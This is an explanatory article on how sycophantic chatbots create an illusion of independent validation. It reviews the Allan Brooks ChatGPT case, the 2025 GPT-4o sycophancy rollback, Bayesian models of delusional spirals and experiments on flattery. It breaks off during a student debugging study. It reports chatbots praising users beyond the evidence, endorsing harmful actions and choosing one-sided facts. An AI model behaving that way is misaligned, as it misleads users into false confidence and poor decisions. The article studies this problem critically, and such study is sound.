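# Self-validation illusions when ideas are developed in conversation with a chatbot

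## What would make a chatbot's approval count as evidence for an idea?

A self-validation illusion is the impression that an idea has passed an outside test when the responses mostly reflected its author's own view. Flattering friends have always been able to produce this illusion, but it has become a more practical concern since people began to develop theories, arguments and research plans with AI assistants. An assistant, or chatbot, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, is a conversational program built on a large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The author usually works with it in a critique loop, presenting an idea, receiving comments, revising the idea and presenting it again.

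*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine account that quotes the chats at length, describes an extreme case. On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, opened ChatGPT after watching a video about pi with his son. He asked what mathematicians find when they find more digits of pi, and whether perfect circles exist in nature. When he remarked that this seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages, it was ranking him with the most advanced thinkers in physics. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He pointed out that he had never finished high school, and ChatGPT cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent.

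Over the next days Brooks and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed mathematics in which numbers change over time, and ChatGPT said that it had broken modern encryption. Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian federal police and many cryptographers, almost none of whom replied. He also described the theory to Google's Gemini, in terms he later recognised as leading, and Gemini answered that if it were viable he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he asked Gemini again in a new chat, presenting the theory as a neutral hypothetical, and it put the odds that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%". Brooks carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that none of it was true.

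Brooks told his story to The New York Times that summer and sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November. In the interview for Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he said that he had no history of mental health problems and that the authorities' silence had begun to weaken his certainty before Gemini ended it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole transcript of more than a million words over 300 hours. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on one stretch of over 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of them and flattered him as unique in 91%.

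The press calls episodes like the later weeks of Brooks's story "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* says the label covers delusions that develop or deepen alongside heavy chatbot use and is not a clinical diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that researchers who read transcripts from 19 troubled conversations repeatedly found encouragement of grandeur, affectionate language from the chatbot, and a user who believed it was sentient. The ordinary error is less dramatic. A researcher asks an assistant to criticise a draft, fixes what the comments mention, asks again, and ends up giving the idea a 70% chance when the exchange justified 40%. She is not delusional and may be a good scientist. Between these cases are people who are sane but wrongly believe they have made a discovery. The LessWrong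 post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns them that far more people have fooled themselves this way than have found anything. Brooks's case is useful here mainly for its first few days, when, like the researcher, he offered an idea, got praise, and raised his estimate of it.

### Why assistants lean towards agreement

Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters even slightly favour answers that side with the user, the reward model learns that preference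 and training passes it on to the assistant, even though nobody involved asks for flattery. The result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the evidence supports.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports early evidence from five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers asked them to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, changing only a short sentence about the user's attitude to the text. GPT-4 then rated how positive the comments were, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares texts). The comments were more positive when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and less positive when the user claimed to dislike it.

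To find out why, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared, labelled each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model of the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But the effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

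Training can amplify a chatbot's small bias toward agreement, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised model, training reweights each possible answer by a factor of e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a base model goes along with a user's mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one unit higher than every correction, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If corrections score higher, training makes agreement rarer. To measure how often agreement scores higher, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user held a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly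 30–40% of the prompts, which is a large share for a system that people use as a critic.

Human ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to finished release. The base models already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. They rarely abandoned a stated answer because the user objected, but every later version showed this tendency, including those trained only on example answers, without preference ratings. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how much a current assistant overpraises a research proposal. Still, both tendencies could affect a critique loop, because the author presents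 the idea as her own view and argues back when it is criticised.

In April 2025, ChatGPT users saw how a change in the ratings used for training can affect a chatbot's answers. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly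 off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

Brooks began his conversation on 6 May, after the rollback, so the withdrawn update cannot explain what happened to him. The version that OpenAI had restored as the balanced one was agreeable enough for it to happen. His context may have made things worse. Context is the text an assistant bases its answer on, including the earlier conversation and any stored memory of the user. ChatGPT had become able to draw on a user's past chats that April, and OpenAI reported that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The second Gemini chat came close to a fresh session, which is a new conversation without the earlier context or stored memory.

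### What an approval is worth

Sycophancy differs between models and changes with each release, so a general discount on praise would soon be out of date. What stays fixed is the arithmetic. The worth of a verdict is its likelihood ratio: how much more often the assistant gives that verdict to good ideas than to bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then takes one line:

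odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 carries no information, however warm the wording.

Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right, and an assistant praises 95% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones (the rates are invented for illustration). Among 1,000 such ideas, the assistant would praise 95 of the 100 good ones and 810 of the 900 bad ones. So 95 of the 905 praised ideas are good, and praise raises the chance that an idea is right from 10% to about 10.5%. The other 810 are false approvals, in which the assistant judges a flawed idea or plan to be sound. An experiment or argument is sound if it can support the conclusion it is meant to support. The author would learn more if the assistant withheld praise. It does so for 5% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, which halves the odds that the idea is right and lowers its chance to about 5%.

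Telling the assistant to be brutal may change only its leniency, which is how readily it approves ideas in general, good or bad. The author needs discrimination, which is how far its verdicts differ between good ideas and bad ones. An assistant that praises 10% of good ideas and 9.5% of bad ones would seem harsh, but its rare praise would be almost no evidence that an idea is good, because the ratio of those two rates is only about 1.05. If an assistant praises half of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, the ratio is 5, and its approval raises the probability that the same idea is good from 10% to about 36%.

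Suppose the author goes through the loop five times and receives praise each time. She knows that assistants flatter, so she assigns each round a ratio of only 3, and she treats the rounds as separate signals. Her odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 five times raises them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. At the true ratio of 1.06, five separate signals would have raised the probability to just under 13%, and she would need about a hundred to reach 96%.

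Even 13% is too generous, because the rounds are not independent. Evidence is independent when its errors come from a different source than those in the evidence one already has. Five verdicts from one assistant in one conversation share the model's blind spots, the author's framing and the record of earlier praise. If her description hid a flaw in the first round, it probably hides it in the fifth, so all five approvals are worth little more than one. Other people's approval is not automatically independent either. Early on, Brooks sent screenshots of the chats to four old friends, and their enthusiasm encouraged him. But the friends were reacting to ChatGPT's presentation of the theory, so any error in it reached him again through each of them.

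Suspecting flattery is not enough either. Brooks suspected it and carried on. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user who suspects flattery can spiral into delusion.

### Objections and approvals

So far we have considered only the assistant's verdicts. Real comments also contain reasons, which an author can sometimes judge without knowing how reliable their source is. Suppose the assistant objects that the control group in a planned experiment receives the same instructions as the treatment group. The author can check the protocol, and whether the objection is right doesn't depend on who or what raised it.

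A user can check an objection by looking at the specific flaw it identifies. To confirm "I see no problems," she would have to repeat the whole search for flaws herself. She therefore has to rely on the critic's record, because a good critic and a poor one could word this approval the same way. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being sound and the critic raises no false alarms. If the critic catches 90% of fatal flaws, its approval is 10 times as likely for a sound idea as for a fatally flawed one, which raises the idea's chance of being sound to about 53%. If it catches 20%, the ratio is 1.25 and the chance rises to about 12%.

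Objections are not always easier to check than praise. A complaint that the framework "needs more rigour" is as hard to check as vague praise, and some support is easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify line by line. Fixing five real errors improves a draft, but the underlying idea may still be hopeless, because the assistant may have found only the errors that were easy to find. Even so, the fixes can make the author feel that the idea has survived scrutiny.

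Repeated critique by a chatbot counts as scrutiny only if its verdicts vary with the quality of the ideas. The user can check this only by showing it ideas whose merit she already knows, including bad ones. The chatbot's errors also have to be independent of hers, which they aren't if it knows the idea only through her enthusiastic summary.

A bad verdict must also be able to make her drop the idea. Brooks got one independent opinion in the middle of his spiral, when his older brother visited and told him to snap out of it. He took the remark to ChatGPT, which explained at length why his brother was mistaken, and he went on. The same failure looks more respectable in ordinary research, where an author can revise and resubmit until someone praises the work. Suppose the good critic from before, which approves half of good ideas and a tenth of bad ones, lets authors submit each idea up to ten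 times, with new wording but the same substance, and judges each version afresh. Nearly every good idea is eventually approved, but so are 65% of bad ones, and the ratio of the two approval rates falls from 5 to about 1.5.

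## Can agreement mislead someone who reasons well?

The author who turned five rounds of praise into 96% confidence overrated each verdict and mistakenly counted all five as separate evidence. In 2026, two groups of researchers examined whether agreement can also mislead a careful reasoner. Both modelled a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly to everything the assistant tells her and doesn't want any particular answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derived how her beliefs change and then ran an experiment on people. Chandra and colleagues simulated whole conversations.

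### Examples that come from the user's own hypothesis

In Batista and Griffiths's model, a user gives each of several hypotheses a probability. She picks one, choosing more probable hypotheses more often, and tells the assistant about it. The assistant answers with a new example. An unbiased assistant ignores what she said and draws the example from the world. After many examples, her belief settles on the hypothesis that best predicts what the world produces, which is the true one if she has thought of it. A sycophantic assistant draws the example from what her chosen hypothesis predicts. She doesn't know this, and updates as if the example had come from the world.

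Suppose 3/5 of the examples in the world favour hypothesis A if A is true, but only 2/5 do if the alternative, B, is true. An example that favours A therefore multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and one that favours B divides them by 1.5. The user starts out 60% sure of A, so she names A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The sycophantic assistant picks its example as if the hypothesis she named were true, so the chance that the example favours A is 0.6 × 3/5 + 0.4 × 2/5, or 52%. Such an example raises her belief in A to about 69%, and one that favours B lowers it to 50%. Her average belief afterwards is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%, which is 60%, the same as before.

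This is no accident of the numbers. Write p(h) for her belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the chance of seeing example d if h is true. Then:

average new belief in h = Σ_d [ p(d|h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d|h′) p(h′) ] × Σ_h* p(d|h*) p(h*)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The sum after it is the actual probability that the assistant produces example d, given that she names each hypothesis h* as often as she believes it. This sum equals the denominator inside the brackets, so the two cancel, and the remaining terms add up to p(h), her old belief. The result doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true. She gives each example a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but the real ratio is 1, because the assistant would have produced the example just as often if she were wrong.

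Individual users' beliefs move apart even though the average stays the same. If 1,000 users all start at 60% for A, then after one example about 520 of them are at 69% and 480 are at 50%. Those at 69% now name A more often, so they get more examples that favour A. Over further rounds the gap widens until about 600 users are certain of A and 400 are certain of B, which leaves the average at 60%. If B is true, those 600 users have become certain of something false without making any calculation error. The split is the same if each user picks one hypothesis at the start and sticks to it, since all her later examples then come from that hypothesis.

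### A simulated conversation

The sycophantic assistant in this derivation has no contact with the world at all. Real assistants know a great deal, so Chandra and colleagues built one that mixes information with flattery. Their user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and voices the opposite worry in the remaining 30%.
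2. The assistant privately looks up two new facts, like two headlines from that day's news. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The assistant chooses what to tell her. With a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
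4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The user started each conversation 50% confident in the false answer. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if that confidence reached 99% at any point.

Twelve confirmations in a row are enough to take an even prior past 99%, because each confirming fact multiplies the odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and 1.5¹² is about 130. If the conversation also includes disconfirming facts, the user needs twelve more confirming facts than disconfirming ones. Smaller errors take far fewer confirmations. Three move a researcher from 40% to 69%, roughly the ordinary overestimate that a critique loop can produce.

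The simplest user in the simulations naively believes that the assistant always reports a random fact. When the sycophancy rate is 0, she is right, and the chance that facts supporting the false opinion ever outnumber those supporting the truth by twelve is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. Spirals were significantly more common than this baseline at every higher rate, even at 0.1. At a rate of 1, they occurred in half of the conversations, because the answers contained no information and she was equally likely to end up on either side. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate a rate of 50–70% for real models, based on earlier measurements. At 50%, a user who voices the false opinion hears it confirmed 70% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial assistant.

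False claims alone could explain some of this, so the researchers also simulated an assistant that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate above 0. Random errors don't depend on the user's opinion, so they don't push her further the way she has started to lean.

Spirals became rarer when the assistant could state only true facts, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate, again significantly from 0.1 upwards. The assistant can still mislead the user by choosing which of two facts to state. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. For a true opinion, the chance is 84%. This difference favours the true opinion, but a little bad luck early on can settle the conversation on the false one. If the assistant always picks the more flattering fact and the conversation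 has no time limit, these rules lead to false certainty in about 15% of cases. A larger stock of facts makes matters worse. With five to choose from, at least one supports the false opinion 92% of the time, and an assistant trained on most of the literature on a topic has far more than five.

The word "ideal" in the paper's title means only that the naive user calculates perfectly. She is still wrong about where her evidence comes from. Economists call such a person a misspecified Bayesian, which *Misspecified Bayesianism* defines as an agent who applies Bayes' rule to a possibly mistaken model of her signals. According to the same paper, when there are finitely many possibilities and she rules none of them out, this requirement places essentially no limit on the belief she ends up with. So it is not very surprising that a flatterer can lead a naive user to any belief. A user who knows about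 the flattery is a harder test of whether agreement can mislead someone who reasons well.

### A user who knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues therefore added an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its claims but not how often the assistant is sycophantic. She starts out considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and in each round she updates her beliefs about the rate and about vaccines together. On average she estimates the rate well. If it is high, she learns to ignore the assistant, and her belief about vaccines stays near 50%.

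She spiralled much less often than the naive user at every rate, but at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 she still spiralled significantly more often than she did with an impartial assistant. Her risk declined from 0.6 upwards because she can recognise constant flattery when the assistant supports her both when she says that vaccines are safe and when she says that they are dangerous. Occasional flattery is harder to detect, because a run of agreement might also come from an honest assistant talking to someone who is right.

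Restricting the assistant to true facts helped the naive user but made flattery more effective against the informed one. Under this restriction, the informed user spiralled more often as the sycophancy rate rose, and significantly more often than the baseline at rates of 0.2 and above. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing false ones. Checking the assistant's citations would not reveal the selection either, since each one would be accurate.

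Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics, can help explain how someone can be misled by a strategy she understands. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the theory with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He can choose how to investigate, but he must report the result honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would get him convictions in 30% of cases, so he instead chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts all 60. She does so even though she knows how the prosecutor designed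 the investigation and makes no mistake in her reasoning.

So knowing a source's strategy doesn't cancel its influence, but the courtroom example also shows that this influence is limited. The judge's average belief is still 30%, since she is at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40. The prosecutor succeeds by raising her belief just to her threshold in many cases. A spiral requires 99% confidence, and a user who understands her source correctly is right in 99 out of 100 cases at that level. If both answers are equally likely at the start, she can therefore become that confident in the false one in at most about 1% of conversations. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible. She can be wrong more often at particular rates, where she misjudges how much flattery she is getting.

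Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can be small once the user is informed or the assistant is factual, but argue that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about public health, but it is a much weaker finding than The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. The evidence comes from simulations, and most of the harm falls on users who wrongly believe their assistant is impartial. For someone developing a research idea, though, 99% is too high a threshold, because she might spend six months on an idea she considers 50% likely to work. At thresholds near 50%, even a user who understands the flattery can end up acting on many bad ideas, just as the judge convicts 30 innocent people.

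### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and then proposed triples that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so each of these triples fitted and seemed to confirm the guess. Someone who proposed 1-2-3 would have learned that the guess was too narrow.

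Psychologists often cite the puzzle as evidence of confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that much of what is called confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, in which people check cases that should come out positive if their belief is true. This is often a sensible way to search, especially when what they are looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is too narrow, covering only some of the cases that are really positive and no others, because then every positive test succeeds.

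In the new version the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied the triples. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6 in the first round and a new triple in each of the next two. In every round they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The researchers divided the participants into five groups and gave the assistant different instructions for each.

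| Group | How the assistant chose triples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Triples that fitted the rule but broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but an instruction to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Triples that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
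| Default | No instruction beyond running the task | 5.9% |

Participants with the default assistant found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random triples, yet their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the last, while the random group's fell by 56.8. Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming group. Even among people who never found the rule, confirming triples raised confidence by 10.5 points and disconfirming triples lowered it by 15.8.

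The rise in confidence can be reasonable. If someone drew triples at random from all even numbers, a second triple that also went up by two would be a remarkable coincidence. A participant who believes the triples are random draws should therefore become more confident in the narrow rule. As in the model, her error is about where the examples came from. Warm words don't seem to have been the main problem, since participants in the agreeable group found the rule at least as often as those with the default assistant.

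The most striking contrast is between the random and default groups, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Of the planned comparisons of discovery, the difference between confirming and disconfirming triples could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and the difference between the default assistant and disconfirming triples only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The planned comparisons of confidence gave much clearer results.

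Dropout was uneven, but not enough to account for the differences between the groups. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the ones who felt most lost. But even if all of the missing 16.1% had failed to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times that of the default group. And if the missing participants' confidence had risen as much as the default group's, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 47 points.

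The confidence figures are harder to interpret. Participants could change their guess between rounds, and the researchers compared the first and last ratings even if the guess had changed. Part of the 56.8-point fall may therefore come from people who had just abandoned a guess and had little faith in its replacement. That would still be a healthier reaction than growing surer of a wrong rule, but the fall doesn't measure how much confidence they lost in their original guess.

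A bigger limitation is that the puzzle was abstract, had only three rounds and took most people about five minutes. In Wason's version, a person with a bad guess could discover the mistake by proposing an unusual triple, but here participants couldn't test anything themselves and depended entirely on the assistant's choices. A scientist who relies on a chatbot to select findings that bear on her hypothesis is in a similar position until she runs an experiment of her own.

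### Users who correct for flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the worry behind both models on a much wider range of problems. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a pool of 30, including investments, tax estimates, donations and forecasts. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with a prompt that imitated ordinary consumer products.

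The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If users took these considerations at face value, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this. Instead, the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot. Participants also became somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

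A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. With this version, the narrowing almost disappeared, but the two sides still didn't move apart. So the extra sycophancy did pull people towards their initial view, as the two models predict, but the useful information in the same conversations worked against this effect.

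Conlon and Schwardmann offer a small model of their own to explain this. The assistant has an honest estimate of the best answer and shifts it by some amount, the slant, towards the user's leaning. A user who knows the usual slant can subtract it. For two users who start on opposite sides, the change in the gap between them is:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

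Here w is the weight that users put on the assistant's advice. If the slant matches what users expected, they move closer together, however large the slant is. They move apart only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the initial gap. The model also predicts that people who underestimate sycophancy will converge less. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

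The three models differ mainly in how much information can be recovered after correcting for flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a fixed correction recovers an honest estimate. Batista and Griffiths's sycophantic assistant provides no information to recover. Chandra and colleagues describe a case in between, in which some information gets through but the distortion changes from round to round, so no fixed correction removes it.

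Which model fits depends on how much information the assistant has about the question. It has a lot about tax brackets and index funds, but it may have very little about whether a new theory is true, and then its answer could consist mostly of the author's view and the slant. The experiment also used single conversations of about three minutes, in which participants did not revise their ideas and ask again. Participants became more confident in their decisions even on tasks without a correct answer, where it is impossible to tell whether the confidence was justified.

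### Evidence from outside the conversation

The simulated users of Chandra and colleagues can only voice opinions and listen to the assistant. They never look anything up or talk to anyone else. Real transcripts at least support the idea of a feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses about 390,000 messages from delusional conversations between people and chatbots. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Because these conversations were already delusional, they can't show how often such a loop leads to a false belief.

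Two later papers by one group add outside influences to the theory. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes belief as a ball rolling in a landscape. When flattery is weak, the landscape has a single valley, and the user's own scepticism brings her back to it. Once the combined strength of the assistant's echoing and her liking for flattery passes a threshold, the landscape can split into two valleys, one on each side of the question, and she can get stuck in the wrong one. Strong, genuine evidence can push her out, but in the paper's equations the assistant retrieves that evidence from the internet and passes it to her. If the assistant picks sources to suit her current belief, the evidence becomes another form of flattery, and escape is much harder.

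*Teacher Knows It Best*, by the same researchers (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), surrounds each user with other people. A few well-connected "teachers" who are moving towards the truth can pull the whole network out of a shared delusion. This result assumes that the teachers find the truth by themselves and ignore everyone else's opinion, so it explains how a correction spreads but leaves open whether anyone will have one. Brooks's friends were not teachers in this sense, because they got the theory from him and ChatGPT.

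Looking things up may not be enough if the user does it selectively. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to seem as reliable in the user's field as it is in the fields the company advertises. Like the prosecutor, the company commits in advance to a strategy, here for training the assistant, and the user knows what it is. If she checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, because bold answers make the assistant look well informed. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what she already believes. The paper doesn't show that any company trains its models for this reason, but many writers do check in this way, examining every objection closely and accepting agreement without checking it.

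The timing of outside advice also matters. Suppose a user has heard twelve confirmations and then consults an independent expert, who is ten times as likely to reject a bad idea as a good one. If she had asked at the start, when she was 50% sure the idea was good, a rejection would have lowered her confidence to 9%. After the twelve confirmations, her odds are about 130 to 1, and the same rejection only lowers them to 13 to 1, which leaves her 93% sure.

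## Do people notice when an assistant is only agreeing with them?

A real user, unlike the informed user in the simulations, sees only the assistant's answers, and she can correct for flattery only if she recognises it. Stanford University (2026) quotes the linguist Dan Jurafsky as saying that users are aware of the flattery but don't realise that it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

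### Advice about personal conflicts

Jurafsky was commenting on a study he wrote with Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 requests for general advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers then tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegal conduct and other harms.

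The paper's main figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be the average gap between AI and human rates in percentage points. The gap on the Reddit posts is partly due to how the posts were selected, which set the human rate at zero. The researchers also left out answers that took no clear side, which for a typical model were more than two thirds of its answers to the advice questions. When they counted every answer, nearly all the models still endorsed users more often than humans did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but people's reactions to agreement probably change more slowly.

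Cheng and colleagues studied those reactions in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

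After these live chats, people who used the supportive version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who used the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined conflicts, the differences in feeling right were 2.04 and 1.53 points. These experiments had no neutral version, so the differences combine the effects of support and criticism. The critical version was also harsher than an ordinary chatbot, so switching from a typical assistant to a balanced one would probably have a smaller effect.

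Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the supportive AI more. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from a person trusted the source more, but supportive replies swayed both groups about equally, and a general distrust of AI did not protect participants from being swayed.

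Stanford's account adds that participants reported both versions to be objective "at the same rate", which suggests that they couldn't tell the difference, but the evidence for this is thin. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4o searched participants' written comments for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased, and found them in 7% of comments on the supportive version and 8% of comments on the critical one (p = 0.18). More than nine in ten comments didn't mention objectivity, and the researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory. A stronger result comes from the experiment that varied the supposed source, in which participants rated the adviser's objectivity. Support swayed people more if they considered the adviser objective.

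### Political opinions

People may partly judge whether a chatbot is biased by whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants in total had short conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, one group discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their view, and another group with a version instructed to question it. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

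Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to push people in a particular direction.

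An author who accepts a critic's approval but dismisses its rejections as bias can become overconfident, even if the critic is good. Suppose she thinks each of her ideas has a 50% chance of being good, and the critic approves half of good ideas and a tenth of bad ones. It approves 30% of her ideas, and an approval should raise her estimate to 83%. It rejects the other 70%, and a rejection should lower her estimate to 36%. If she dismisses every rejection, her estimate stays at 50% in those cases, and her average estimate after one verdict is 60% instead of 50%.

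In the third experiment, some chatbots supported or challenged the participant with facts, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, where an instruction to praise did no clear additional harm. One-sided facts are also harder to notice than compliments, because the user can't see what the assistant left out. If she tells it to stop complimenting her, she may remove the most visible warning sign of sycophancy without changing which facts it selects.

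### Students with a faulty program

Sycophancy might be easier to notice when a problem has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave two programs to repair to 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each trained a machine-learning model to make predictions and contained four planted mistakes, such as forgetting to shuffle the data. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help.

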